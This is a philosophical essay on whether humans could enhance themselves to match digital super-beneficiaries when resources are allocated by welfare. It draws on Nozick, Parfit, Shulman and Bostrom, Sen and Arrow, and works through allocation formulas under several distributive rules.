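# Human self-enhancement to match digital super-beneficiaries when resources follow welfare

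## Super-beneficiaries and allocation by welfare

A super-beneficiary is a being that gets far more well-being out of a given amount of resources than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom introduced the term in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) when discussing digital minds, which run on computer hardware and have interests that matter morally for their own sake. Such minds do not exist yet, or exist at most in a very limited form, but Shulman and Bostrom think they may become practical in the foreseeable future.

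Many people believe, at least some of the time, that scarce resources should go where they do the most good. Among humans this belief has fairly mild consequences, because human bodies and brains are so alike that nobody gains a thousand times more than a neighbour from the same meal. But digital minds might be able to turn the same money or electricity into vastly more welfare, or well-being, than humans can (both terms here mean how well a life goes for the one who lives it). If so, the same belief would imply that nearly everything should go to them.

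Humans could refuse to build digital super-beneficiaries, or protect their own share of resources in law. They could also try to change themselves so that they too gain more from resources and have a stronger claim to them.

### The monster and the multitude

The older name for a super-beneficiary is "utility monster". Robert Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, used the idea against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the greatest total welfare. He imagined beings who get "enormously greater gains in utility" from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Each transfer from a human to the monster raises the total, so the theory seems to require transfers until the humans have nothing left. Nozick thought this plainly unacceptable. The passage is part of a discussion of animals, and he noticed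 that humans might be in the monster's position there, always gaining more from an animal's sacrifice than the animal loses.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied that nobody can really picture the monster. Several billion people would be living on starvation rations, and a small fraction of the monster's wealth would relieve them. For this to maximize total welfare, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as any life we know. Parfit compared the gap to the one between a fortunate human and a barely conscious oyster. He also suspected that people faced with such a god-like being might begin to doubt their right to equality with it. In 1984 he still allowed that an impossible case can partly test a moral principle, but *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 1986) argued that a case we cannot even imagine does not test one at all.

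But Parfit also described a utility monster that is easy to imagine. It is an enormous population whose lives contain nothing but "muzak and potatoes" and are only just worth living. Each life holds very little happiness, but with enough of them the total exceeds that of ten billion excellent lives, just as the greatest mass of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles holding one drop each. Anyone who wants the greatest total must therefore prefer the larger population. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and found it very hard to accept.

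He did not think humanity could ever face that choice in practice. Bringing a human life up to the point where it starts to be worth living takes a lot of resources, and those resources add nothing to the surplus of happiness over suffering. However, this obstacle depends on how many resources a life requires, which is one of the main ways computers might differ from bodies.

### Nine paths to superhuman welfare

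Shulman and Bostrom replace the word "monster", which they consider an insulting name for beings with great needs or extraordinarily good lives, with two terms. A super-beneficiary is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". A super-patient has superhuman moral status, meaning that its interests count for more than a human's even when they are no stronger.

The difference is easy to lose, so take a human and a digital mind in equal pain. If relieving the digital mind matters more, although the pain is the same, the digital mind is a super-patient. If relief matters equally whoever gets it, but a dollar buys the digital mind ten times as much relief, then it is a super-beneficiary. Whether super-patients are possible is controversial. Some philosophers hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing can have more, while others, such as Shelly Kagan,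 think that status rises with psychological capacities and could rise past ours. Shulman and Bostrom mostly leave that dispute alone. They need only the weaker assumption that digital minds could have at least human status, and then they list nine ways in which such minds might become super-beneficiaries:

- Reproductive capacity: anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a digital population could grow within years by as much as a human one would in centuries.
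- Cost of living: computing power and virtual goods will probably cost much less than food, housing and transport for a human body.
- Subjective speed: on fast hardware a mind could live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.
- Hedonic skew: designers could leave out the boredom, tolerance and chronic pain that keep humans away from the happy end of their own scale.
- Hedonic range: designers might also build minds that feel pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce.
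- Inexpensive preferences: a mind could want things that are trivially easy to provide, such as the pressing of a particular red button.
- Preference strength: a mind could want things more strongly than any human wants anything.
- Objective list goods and flourishing: a mind could have more knowledge, achievement, virtue or friendship than a human life has room for.
- Mind scale: the size of mind that yields the most welfare for its cost may be much smaller or much larger than a human's.

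Several of these paths depend on what welfare is. Hedonic skew and range matter if welfare is pleasure, the two preference paths matter if it is getting what one wants, and the eighth path matters if some things are good for a person whatever that person feels about them. Cost of living matters on almost any account of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom's case rests on the number of paths, because a sceptic has to rule out all of them.

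Preference strength looks like the weakest of these paths. In the standard theory of rational choice, a utility function represents how an agent ranks its options, including gambles. Multiplying every number in the function by a thousand does not change the agent's choices. The theory therefore gives the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Comparing how strongly two minds want something requires something else, such as emotional intensity.

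The idea that digital minds could have a wider hedonic range than humans is also speculative, but an evolutionary argument supports it. A few moments in a fire can end all of an animal's remaining chances to reproduce, and no single meal or mating adds nearly as much to those chances per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. The designer of a digital mind would not have to keep this asymmetry.

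*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that reproductive capacity does not fit the definition of a super-beneficiary. A super-beneficiary is an individual who converts resources into its own well-being better than any human can, whereas a billion copies with ordinary human needs outweigh humanity only as a group. The objection seems right about the definition. It matters little to someone adding up total welfare, but it matters a good deal to a human hoping to compete, because becoming happier or needing fewer resources is a different project from becoming more numerous.

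Subjective speed partly answers Parfit's complaint that nobody can imagine the utility monster. To picture a single life with thousands of good years in each calendar year, we only have to imagine an ordinary good life that is subjectively much longer, rather than some unheard-of ecstasy.

"Capacity for welfare" can mean how much welfare a being can have or how much it can gain from resources, and the two can differ. Suppose a mind's only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. If welfare consists only of getting what one wants, that mind is doing as well as it possibly can, and another dollar would do nothing for it. Marginal welfare, the welfare a being gains from one more unit of resources, is what counts when someone has a dollar to give away.

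### Four rules for dividing resources

How much a super-beneficiary could claim depends on the rule for dividing things up. Four rules cover most of the ground.

Welfare maximisation, the utilitarian rule, sends resources wherever they add most to total welfare. Among humans it usually favours the poor, because a given sum tends to do more for someone who has little. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, pointed out that this is only an empirical generalisation. Sometimes a better-off person would gain more, and a utilitarian then has to favour that person. The same would happen on an enormous scale with super-beneficiaries.

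Parfit calls one alternative the priority view, which holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". Both the size of a benefit and the recipient's absolute level of welfare count. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone is lower down. The view does not fix how much extra weight the worse off should get, so a large enough benefit to someone well off can still outweigh a smaller benefit to someone worse off. Parfit says explicitly that deciding how much weight to give takes judgement, which leaves a lot open when one party can gain thousands of times more than the other.

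The remaining two rules aim to equalize different things. Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) compares them. Under equality of welfare, a society transfers resources until no further transfer would make people more equal in how well their lives go. Under equality of resources, it does so until no further transfer would make their shares more equal. In its simplest form, this second rule gives everyone the same amount. Dworkin imagined a wealthy father writing his will. One child is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and a third is a poet with humble needs. To make his children equally well off, the father has to consider these differences and leave them different sums. To give them equal resources, he may divide the money equally, provided they start out with about the same. Dworkin rejected equality of welfare and went on to defend a version of equality of resources.

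A digital mind that needs few resources to reach a given level of welfare is in something like the poet's position. Its efficiency gives it a strong claim to resources under welfare maximisation but can give it a weak one under equality of welfare.

### Why the problem reaches beyond utilitarianism

A non-utilitarian might naturally conclude that this problem doesn't apply to them, because many moral theories deny that people must give what they own to whoever would enjoy it most. On these views, giving away your own possessions is generous but not required, and giving away other people's is usually wrong.

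Shulman and Bostrom argue that this offers less protection than it seems to, because some widely shared political principles lead to similar trouble. Their example is a universal basic income, which people often propose as a remedy for unemployment caused by advanced AI. Suppose digital minds have at least as good a claim to it as humans do and can copy themselves quickly.

Suppose a state pays out 200 billion dollars a year, split equally among ten million human citizens. Each gets 20,000 dollars, which is enough to live on. A digital mind can live on 20 dollars a year. If 990 million digital minds join the roll and the state still pays everyone the same, each of the billion recipients gets 200 dollars. The digital minds have ten times what they need and the humans starve. Low living costs and large numbers are enough to produce this result, even if nobody tries to maximise anything and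 the digital minds are no happier than humans. Digital workers might well generate a lot of extra tax revenue, which would help for a while, but if nothing restrains copying, the population can keep growing until the stipend is close to a digital mind's subsistence level.

The state could instead pay unequal stipends. Shulman and Bostrom consider rationing on an "equal-benefits basis", which seems to mean that a given benefit counts the same whoever receives it. The money would again go to the digital minds, because the sum that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year. In the invented state, one human's 20,000 dollars would support a thousand digital minds. If the phrase meant that every recipient should end up with the same benefit, more money would go to the humans, who cost more to keep alive.

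Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to avoid this, and think some combination of them is probably necessary. The state could favour humans over digital minds that have equal moral status and greater need, or it could restrict how digital minds reproduce. Both conflict with principles that are important to many non-utilitarians. Voting raises the same difficulty, because under equal suffrage a large enough digital majority would control transfer payments and property laws. Some theories would permit a special privilege for humans, for instance because communities may favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom do not rule this out, but they warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans.

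### Whether humans could do the same

These arguments treat human capacity for welfare as fixed, but it may not be. Shulman and Bostrom describe the good lives that digital minds might have, free of pain and disease, full of happiness, and rich in understanding. In a footnote, they add that some of this could be at least partly open to "enhanced or uploaded human beings". An upload is a human mind that continues as a detailed emulation of its brain on a computer. They don't discuss in the footnote how resources would then be divided. But if a strong capacity for welfare gives digital minds a strong claim to resources, it is hard to see why the same capacity would not give humans the same claim.

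Could humans strengthen their claims to resources by raising their own capacity for welfare? This is three separate questions, and answering yes to one settles very little about the others.

Whether humans could enhance themselves enough to match digital super-beneficiaries depends on technology and on personal identity. Shulman and Bostrom expect that drastically changing a human mind would cost more than building a new one to order, and that the most radical changes might destroy the person they were meant to help.

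Whether self-enhancement would win people more resources depends on the allocation rule and on which capacity they enhance. Under welfare maximisation, people who made themselves much happier at their present income, but no better at turning additional income into welfare, would have no stronger claim to the next dollar. Under equal shares, they would receive the same amount as before. Under equality of welfare, they might even receive less, as the poet does in the father's will.

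Suppose two people would benefit equally from the same grant, one because she was born with a sunny temperament and the other because he paid for a treatment in order to qualify. Someone who cares only about results will see no difference between them. Many others will feel that he has manipulated the system and should not get the grant on those terms. But while his capacity to benefit was raised on purpose, so was that of almost any digital super-beneficiary, since its designers chose how it would feel and what it would want. The difference is that the digital mind had no say. Anyone who would turn the man down and still favour the digital mind has to explain why that difference should decide who gets the money.

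## When a greater capacity for welfare earns a larger share

Whether a greater capacity for welfare earns a larger share depends on both the rule for dividing resources and how quickly the benefit of each additional unit declines.

Suppose a human and a digital mind divide a budget R, with the human receiving x and the digital mind R − x. Each has an efficiency, e, which measures how well they turn resources into welfare. Someone with an e of 2 does as well on one dollar as someone with an e of 1 does on two. The human starts with an e of 1 and the digital mind with an e of 1,000. The question is how x changes when enhancement raises the human's e.

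### When every dollar does equal good

Suppose welfare is simply e·x, so that the millionth dollar does as much good as the first. Write h for the human's efficiency and d for the digital mind's. Total welfare is then

h·x + d·(R − x) = d·R + (h − d)·x

Suppose a human and a digital mind share a fixed budget, and each gets a constant amount of welfare from every unit of resources. Total welfare is then greatest when the whole budget goes to whichever of them gets more welfare per unit. If the digital mind gets 1,000 per unit, a human who improves from 1 to 999 still receives nothing, while one who reaches 1,001 receives the whole budget. If both get exactly 1,000, every division gives the same total.

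This is the purest form of Nozick's utility monster. The forum post *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* defines the monster as a creature whose returns never diminish, and Nozick's example depends largely on that feature.

Shulman and Bostrom give a reason why the welfare of digital minds might rise almost linearly with resources, though such a relation seems implausible for biological beings. A digital mind can gain subjective time by buying faster hardware, and they expect the gains to be nearly linear at low speeds, with costs rising as speeds approach the limits of technology. Copying has a similar effect for a group. If every copy costs the same and lives equally well, ten times the money buys ten times the total welfare.

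### When returns diminish

Economists often use the natural logarithm, ln, to represent the diminishing returns that humans get from money. Each doubling of resources then adds the same welfare, whether income goes from one thousand to two thousand or from one million to two million. If the human gets x of the total resources R, let the human's welfare be a·ln x and the digital mind's b·ln(R − x), where a and b measure how much each gains from a doubling.

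The human's marginal welfare, the gain from one more dollar, is a/x. The digital mind's is b/(R − x). If either were larger, moving a dollar towards that being would raise the total, so at the best division the two must be equal:

a/x = b/(R − x), which gives x = R·a/(a + b)

The human's and the digital mind's shares are proportional to a and b. If a is 1 and b is 1,000, the human gets 1/1,001 of the budget, or about 0.1%. Raising a to 10 increases that to about 1%. With a budget of a million dollars a year, the human's share rises from $999 to $9,901. Any enhancement increases the human's share in this case, whereas with straight-line welfare it made no difference until the human overtook the digital mind. But a still has to reach 1,000 for the human to get half.

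The human's share never falls to zero, because a/x grows without limit as x shrinks. But the share could still be too small to live on, because the formula doesn't account for the minimum amount of food a body needs.

The two beings' welfare may also grow with resources in different ways. Suppose the human's welfare is a·ln x, while the digital mind's is linear, d·(R − x), because it can keep buying speed. The best division then has a/x = d, so x = a/d. As long as R is larger than a/d, the human gets this fixed sum and every further dollar goes to the digital mind, so economic growth adds nothing to the human's allowance. A tenfold increase in a would still multiply the allowance by ten. This mixed case may be the most realistic so far, if humans reach satiety and digital minds do not.

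### Efficiency without a stronger claim

Now keep the logarithm for both beings but put efficiency inside it, so that welfare is ln(e·x). The logarithm of a product is a sum:

ln(e·x) = ln e + ln x

Efficiency now adds a constant to its owner's welfare, whatever their income. Marginal welfare is 1/x for any e, so the best division gives each being half. This holds whether the efficiencies are 1 and 1,000 or 1 and a million.

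A human whose efficiency rises from 1 to 10 gains exactly as much welfare as a tenfold rise in income would have brought. But the higher efficiency doesn't increase the welfare this person would get from the next dollar.

The two logarithmic cases correspond to two kinds of treatment. A treatment that lets a body thrive on a tenth of the usual food, heating and medicine raises e, while one that makes each doubling of income feel ten times as good raises a. Either could make someone a super-beneficiary if taken far enough, but only the second earns a larger share here. Likewise, a low cost of living may give a single digital mind no special claim to more money, although it lets the same money support many more minds.

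### How fast returns diminish

A more general formula covers the range between these cases and beyond:

welfare = (e·x)^(1−r)/(1−r)

The number r sets how fast returns diminish. At 0 the formula is the straight line, near 1 it behaves like the logarithm, and above 1 returns diminish faster still. Marginal welfare is e^(1−r)·x^(−r), and at the best division it is the same for both beings:

h^(1−r)·x^(−r) = d^(1−r)·(R − x)^(−r)

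Moving the amounts of money to one side and the efficiencies to the other gives

(x/(R − x))^r = (h/d)^(1−r)

and taking the r-th root of both sides gives

x/(R − x) = (h/d)^((1−r)/r)

Shares are therefore proportional to e^((1−r)/r), where e is efficiency. When r is 1/2, the exponent is 1, so shares are proportional to efficiency and the human gets 0.1% of the budget. When r is 2, the exponent is −1/2, so the human gets about 97% of the budget, which is √1,000, or about 31.6, times as much as the digital mind gets.

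The reversal happens because welfare has a ceiling when r is above 1. At r = 2 the formula becomes −1/(e·x), which approaches zero as x grows but never reaches it. The negative values don't matter, because adding a constant to anyone's welfare doesn't change their marginal welfare. A digital mind with an e of 1,000 gets close to its ceiling with very little money. If it and a human had equal shares, the next dollar would add a thousand times more welfare if it went to the human.

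Suppose the human now enhances from 1 to 10. The ratio of the human's share to the digital mind's falls from 31.6 to 10, and the human's share drops from 97% to 91%. But each dollar now goes ten times as far, so the human is much better off, living as well as an unenhanced person would on more than nine times the entire budget. The digital mind also benefits, because its share roughly triples.

The political scientist Benjamin Page (1979), in *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality*, found no hard evidence about how welfare changes with income, though he considered diminishing returns a reasonable assumption. Some economists have suggested values for r. William Neenan (1975), in *Income Redistribution Through Local Government Fiscs*, reports that Shlomo Maital put the figure corresponding to r at 1.5 for the United States. Neenan himself uses 1.0 in his illustrations. The human would get about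 91% of the budget at 1.5 and exactly half at 1.0. At either value, a human who merely became more efficient would not gain resources from a utilitarian.

I wouldn't lean on those numbers for digital minds, however.

They describe humans, and the estimates behind Maital's figure assume that different kinds of goods neither complement nor replace one another. The designers of a digital mind could presumably choose its r as well as its e. Humans might do the same for themselves, and a treatment that removed satiety could strengthen a person's claim to resources in cases where a treatment that improved efficiency would weaken it.

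### Arrow on spending and ability

Economists faced a version of this problem when they asked how a government should divide spending among people of differing ability. Kenneth Arrow (1971), in *A Utilitarian Approach to the Concept of Equality in Public Expenditures*, assumed that a person's utility depends on how much the government spends on them and on a personal characteristic called ability. The government has a fixed sum and wants the greatest total utility. Spending is "input regressive" if the more able receive more of it, "input progressive" if the less able do, and "output regressive" if the more able end up better off.

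*On Education and Distribution* (Hare and Ulph, 1979) applies Arrow's analysis to schooling. The more able end up earning and consuming more, but the amount spent on their education may rise or fall with ability. If the government puts enough weight on equality, it should spend more on the less able, even though the paper assumes that an extra unit of education raises an able student's wage by more than a less able student's.

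The general formula above behaves in the same way. Multiplying a being's share by its efficiency shows how far its resources go, and the product is proportional to e^(1/r). This product rises with e for any positive r, so the more efficient being always gets more out of its share. But its share of the money rises with e only if r is below 1.

Neenan reports that Jerry Green and Eytan Sheshinski replied to Arrow that maximizing total welfare may require spending more on the advantaged if public spending strongly complements the advantages they already have. Digital super-beneficiaries could well fit that description, since extra computing power is most useful to a mind that can run on it.

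In *Targeting Public Services through Unequal Treatment of Unequals*, Audun Langørgen (2008) distinguishes two meanings of "ability". One group has ability dominance over another if it achieves more at every level of spending. It has productivity dominance if it gains more from an extra unit at every level of spending. Langørgen writes about the results of public services, such as test scores, but the distinction applies directly to welfare too. A digital mind whose welfare is ln(e·x) has ability dominance over a human but not productivity dominance. When a group has both, a government has to trade off a higher total against more equal outcomes. Without productivity dominance, that conflict shrinks and may disappear.

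The best policy changes again when people can buy extra education themselves. In Hare and Ulph's model, a government with a fixed education budget then does best if the least able receive only public education and the most able receive none, because the most able buy their own. People in between use both. Within this middle group, the government reduces support as ability rises, by just enough to keep consumption constant. Someone in the group who became more able would therefore earn more but consume no more. A utilitarian government might treat digital minds with good incomes similarly and reserve public money for humans.

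Such results depend on how the government raises its money. *Should educational policies be regressive?* revisits a 2002 model by Gianni De Fraja in which the government could not use an older generation's taxes to educate a younger one. Without that restriction, the best policy is not regressive.

### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Equality of What?* (1979) that maximising total welfare could treat disabled people very badly. In his example, a disabled person, A, gets half as much utility from any given income as B, a "pleasure-wizard", so maximisation gives B more money. If welfare is logarithmic in income, B gets two thirds of the money and A gets one third. A is then worse off both because A gets less utility from the same income and because A has less income.

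Sen acknowledged that someone with lower total utility need not have lower marginal utility, and that if a disabled person would gain more from the next dollar, a utilitarian would give them more. He objected that nothing guarantees this.

Whether it happens depends on what the disability does. If it halves the welfare A gets at every income, it also halves A's marginal welfare, so A gets a smaller share. If it doubles what A has to spend to reach any given level of welfare, the result depends on r. A gets a third of the money when r is 1/2, half when r is 1 and about 59% when r is 2. Many disabilities seem closer to this second description, since they bring extra expenses without reducing enjoyment of the money that is left. Sen's objection still applies to people who are worse off and also gain less from extra money, as might be true of unenhanced humans compared with super-beneficiaries.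 In that case, curing A would bring A more money even though A would need it less.

A utilitarian could reply that people are similar enough for the problem to be rare. Page shows that if everyone has the same utility function and each extra unit of income adds less utility, dividing a fixed income equally gives the greatest total utility. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the equality depends on a coincidence. Page concedes that people may differ, but he recommends presuming that they don't unless there is strong evidence, and giving extra help to people with physical handicaps. He notes that some classical utilitarians credited the wealthy with finer capacities for enjoyment on very little evidence. The presumption is sensible among humans but much harder to extend to digital minds, which may differ from us in almost every relevant way.

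### Priority and equality

The priority view might seem to offer humans better protection, but how much depends on the weight it gives to the worse off. Suppose welfare is the straight line e·x and the priority view counts the square root of each being's welfare. The sum to maximise is

√(h·x) + √(d·(R − x))

Apart from a factor of 2 on both terms, this is the general formula with r at 1/2. The human gets 0.1% of the budget, and about 1% after a tenfold enhancement. At 0.1% the digital mind is a million times better off than the human, having a thousand times the money and getting a thousand times as much from each dollar. (Group prioritarianism, which applies the same kind of curve to the total welfare of whole groups, can give equally lopsided results.)

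Diminishing returns raise the human's share somewhat. If welfare follows the formula with r = 1/2, and the priority view then applies a square root to that welfare, the human gets about 9%.

With welfare of ln(e·x), maximisation gave equal shares. The digital mind is better off at equal shares, so any degree of priority for the worse off moves money to the human. If the weight on a benefit is 1/(e·x), the weighted value of another dollar is 1/(e·x²). This is the same as marginal welfare in the r = 2 case, so the human again gets 97%. Enhancing would now reduce the human's share, whereas under maximisation it would have left the share unchanged.

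Page suggests that utilitarianism could lead to something like the priority view. People who did not know which person they would be might accept lower expected welfare for a smaller risk of misery. In effect, they would give gains in welfare less weight the better off the recipient is, much as the priority view does. Page leaves open how quickly that weight should fall, which determines whether turning resources into welfare more efficiently increases or reduces someone's share.

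Equality of welfare is simpler. With straight-line welfare it requires h·x = d·(R − x), and so

x = R·d/(h + d)

Shares are proportional to 1/e. The human gets 99.9% of the budget at first and 99.0% after raising e from 1 to 10. Both beings end up nearly ten times as well off, because the human was already using almost the whole budget and now gets far more welfare from it.

In a large society, the person who enhances would gain much less. Suppose a thousand people are equally efficient and one of them becomes ten times as efficient. Under equality of welfare, that person's share falls to about a tenth of what it was, and the freed resources are divided among everyone. Everyone, including the person who enhanced, ends up about 0.09% better off. If the treatment had more than a slight downside for its recipient, the gain in welfare would not justify it.

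Dividing resources to equalize welfare also protects humans poorly when there are many digital minds. If one human shares a budget with a thousand digital minds, each 1,000 times as efficient as the human at turning resources into welfare, the human gets half. With a million such minds, the human gets about 0.1%.

Sen discusses a stricter relative of this rule, called leximin. It ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, then by that of the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. In the division between one human and one digital mind, it leads to equal welfare. Sen objects that it ignores how much anyone stands to gain or lose. It ranks welfare levels of 3 and 2 above levels of 4 and 1, and would still do so if the 4 were a 10. It also ignores how many people stand to gain or lose. Sen points to a proof that, under some standard conditions, a rule that gives priority to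 the worse-off only in conflicts between two people implies full leximin. Anyone who accepted those conditions and gave a human this kind of priority over one super-beneficiary would have to give the human priority over a billion.

The table shows the human's share against a single digital mind, first with the human at 1 and the digital mind at 1,000, and then after the human has enhanced to 10. These numbers are values of a in the second row and of e elsewhere.

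| Rule | Shape of welfare | Human's share before | Human's share after | Effect of enhancing on the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare maximisation | e·x | 0% | 0% | None until the human overtakes the digital mind |
| Welfare maximisation | a·ln x | 0.1% | 1% | Rises |
| Welfare maximisation | ln(e·x) | 50% | 50% | None |
| Welfare maximisation | General formula, r = 1/2 | 0.1% | 1% | Rises |
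| Welfare maximisation | General formula, r = 2 | 97% | 91% | Falls, but the human is better off |
| Priority view, square root | e·x | 0.1% | 1% | Rises |
| Priority view, weight 1/(e·x) | ln(e·x) | 97% | 91% | Falls, but the human is better off |
| Equality of welfare | e·x | 99.9% | 99.0% | Falls, but the human is better off |
| Equal division of resources | Any | 50% | 50% | None |

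## The case for humans becoming super-beneficiaries

The main advocates of radical human enhancement argued that people with much greater capacities would have better lives. They were not trying to win a larger share of resources, but their argument still bears on how resources should be divided, because the capacities they want for humans are largely the ones that would make digital minds super-beneficiaries.

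### Why anyone would want it

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, calls a being posthuman if at least one of its central capacities greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. These capacities are healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition (including memory, reasoning, and the appreciation of music and humour), and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and people). He claims that for most people alive today, it could be good to grow into some posthuman way of living. He assumes that humans and posthumans have equal moral status, so the beings he describes might be super-beneficiaries but would not be super-patients.

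Much of Bostrom's evidence is about what people already want. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up tobacco and alcohol. He suspects respondents treated the first question as an idle game and the second as a real choice. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. Bostrom thinks people near the end of the present human lifespan are better judges of the value of extra years than young people are.

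Bostrom makes a similar argument about cognition. Musically gifted people tend to work harder at music than people with no ear for it, and he guesses that they would do so even in solitary confinement, where nobody could pay or admire them. He concludes that although $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, cognitive improvements don't seem to lose value in the same way. The evidence is anecdotal, and he admits that some people may have become gifted because they cared so much about music.

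If he is right, though, enhancement could change how useful money is. A human's share in the formulas above depended heavily on how quickly extra money stops helping. If money can buy capacity and capacity keeps its value, wealth would stay useful long after someone had enough food and housing. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* notes a related suggestion in Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, that an advanced civilisation might invent expensive new ways for humans to reach very high well-being.

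Emotional enhancement is harder to define. Bostrom compares us to children who cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love, and suggests there may be emotions our brains cannot produce. He also imagines a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. Once someone climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea, it would be unreasonable for the tribe to assume that everything valuable lies in the valley. The analogy supports exploring other ways of living, but a larger space of possible lives also contains more terrible ones, and Bostrom says that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

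*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) expresses the same hopes in the voice of a possible future self, who urges humans to secure their lives against ageing and disease, expand their minds and raise their well-being. The future self also warns them to raise well-being slowly, because every emotion has a function and removing some carelessly could impoverish the mind.

David Pearce proposes a more sweeping plan in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). He predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life and replace it with a motivational system based on "heritable gradients of bliss". Differences between good feelings and even better ones would then guide behaviour, as pain and pleasure do now. A burnt hand might feel like a sharp drop from a superb mood to a merely pleasant one.

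A restatement, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2026), treats the hedonic set-point, the genetically anchored level around which a person's mood fluctuates, as the most important influence on how a life feels. But raising someone's set-point might not strengthen their claim to more money, since it might not increase how much they gain from another dollar.

Under welfare maximisation, Pearce's programme of raising hedonic set-points would strengthen people's claims to food and medicine much more than their claims to luxuries, because food and medicine keep them alive. Suppose it costs $20,000 to keep someone alive for a year, and that year contains 2 units of welfare for an ordinary person and 10 for someone with a higher set-point. The money does five times as much good when it keeps the happier person alive.

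In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" paths of development. They think advanced AI could give humans perfect health, extreme longevity and "superhappiness", and that uploads could also think orders of magnitude faster. Offering everyone this option does not imply that those who accept it should later receive more than those who decline.

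### Which paths are open to humans

The table shows how far a human, either in a biological body or as an upload, could follow each of the nine paths that Shulman and Bostrom describe for digital minds. The entries are judgements about what seems possible in principle, since nobody can yet go far along any of the paths.

| Path | Biological human | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | No | Yes, by copying |
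| Cost of living | A little | Yes |
| Subjective speed | No | Yes |
| Hedonic skew | Yes, at a high price | Yes |
| Hedonic range | Doubtful | Possibly |
| Inexpensive preferences | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits |
| Preference strength | Unclear | Unclear |
| Objective list goods and flourishing | Partly | Mostly |
| Mind scale | Barely | Only if larger minds do better |

Copying an upload would not make it a super-beneficiary if each copy is a new person, because each copy would have its own claim and the original's claim would stay the same. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might instead count as a second instance of the same person. That person could then use twice the resources to live two lives at once, and their welfare would rise almost in proportion to the resources.

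Biological humans could lower their cost of living somewhat, since preventing disease and ageing would remove some large expenses, but they would still have to eat. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. An upload might not do quite so well, because a copied human brain would include a lot of machinery that a designer could leave out. *Questions about and Objections to* objects that they give little evidence about digital living costs beyond the falling price of hardware. If Shulman and Bostrom are right, an upload's low costs would help most in an emergency, because the upload would be very cheap to save. As the logarithmic example showed, low costs need not earn anyone more spending money.

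Both biological humans and uploads could change their hedonic skew, the fraction of time they spend at the happy end of their range. Shulman and Bostrom think the technology to do this to humans would probably arrive shortly before or after mature machine intelligence. Removing boredom and tolerance could also strengthen a person's claim to further resources, because the tenth concert would be as enjoyable as the first. However, *Questions about and Objections to* warns that a mind that never tires of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good for people, might not mind. But if the best lives contain a balance of goods, boredom is useful, and a human who gave it up could end up worse off.

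It is less clear whether anyone could extend their hedonic range. Bostrom thinks there may be a limit to how happy present-day humans can be for long without mania or some other imbalance, though minds built differently might be much happier and still function. *Questions about and Objections to* expresses scepticism that the maximum intensity of pleasure differs between minds, because it is hard to say what would make one mind's pleasure more intense than another's.

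A commenter on that post suggested a way around the problem. Engineers could make a digital copy of a human brain and change the copy in steps, each meant to make its experiences more intense. The upload could compare its experiences before and after each change, although the commenter was not sure that its answers would be valid. If this works, it favours the human route, because a mind designed from scratch has no earlier self as a baseline.

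Changing one's preferences does little to strengthen a claim to resources, though it looks easier. Someone who came to care only about whether a red button had been pressed would soon have no use for another dollar, and would have abandoned nearly everything they used to care about. On some theories, such a life would not be a good one anyway. Shulman and Bostrom mention philosophers who exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. A more attractive option is to keep ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement and satisfy them cheaply in virtual reality, which would have much the same effect as a lower cost of living.

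If the method of comparing preferences gives every agent equal weight, nobody gains much by wanting things more strongly. Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods ignore emotion and could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind. If emotional intensity makes a preference strong, humans could strengthen their preferences by enhancing their emotions, and this path would be largely the same as the hedonic ones.

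Objective goods suit humans better. Longer lives and better minds would allow more knowledge and deeper friendships, and people who already share decades of history would have a head start over newly made minds. Shulman and Bostrom also cite Hurka and Tasioulas's account of achievement, in which the best achievements meet difficult goals through plans with many layers of smaller plans. Such projects can absorb enormous resources, so they could support a continuing claim to more. Moral virtue is the exception, because every adult human has already done wrong and no treatment can erase that record, whereas a digital mind could start life knowing right from wrong and never do wrong.

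Changing the size of their minds would help humans only if larger minds get more welfare from the same resources. An uploaded person could then add hardware and grow. If tiny minds do better, humans cannot compete, because a person who shrank to the mental size of an insect would no longer exist to benefit.

### Faster minds and people who already exist

Subjective speed might add more to an upload's claim on resources than anything else. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) says humans will probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run. Computer clocks already run millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom cite Robin Hanson's estimate that returns to speed would stay nearly linear until a mind ran well beyond human speed.

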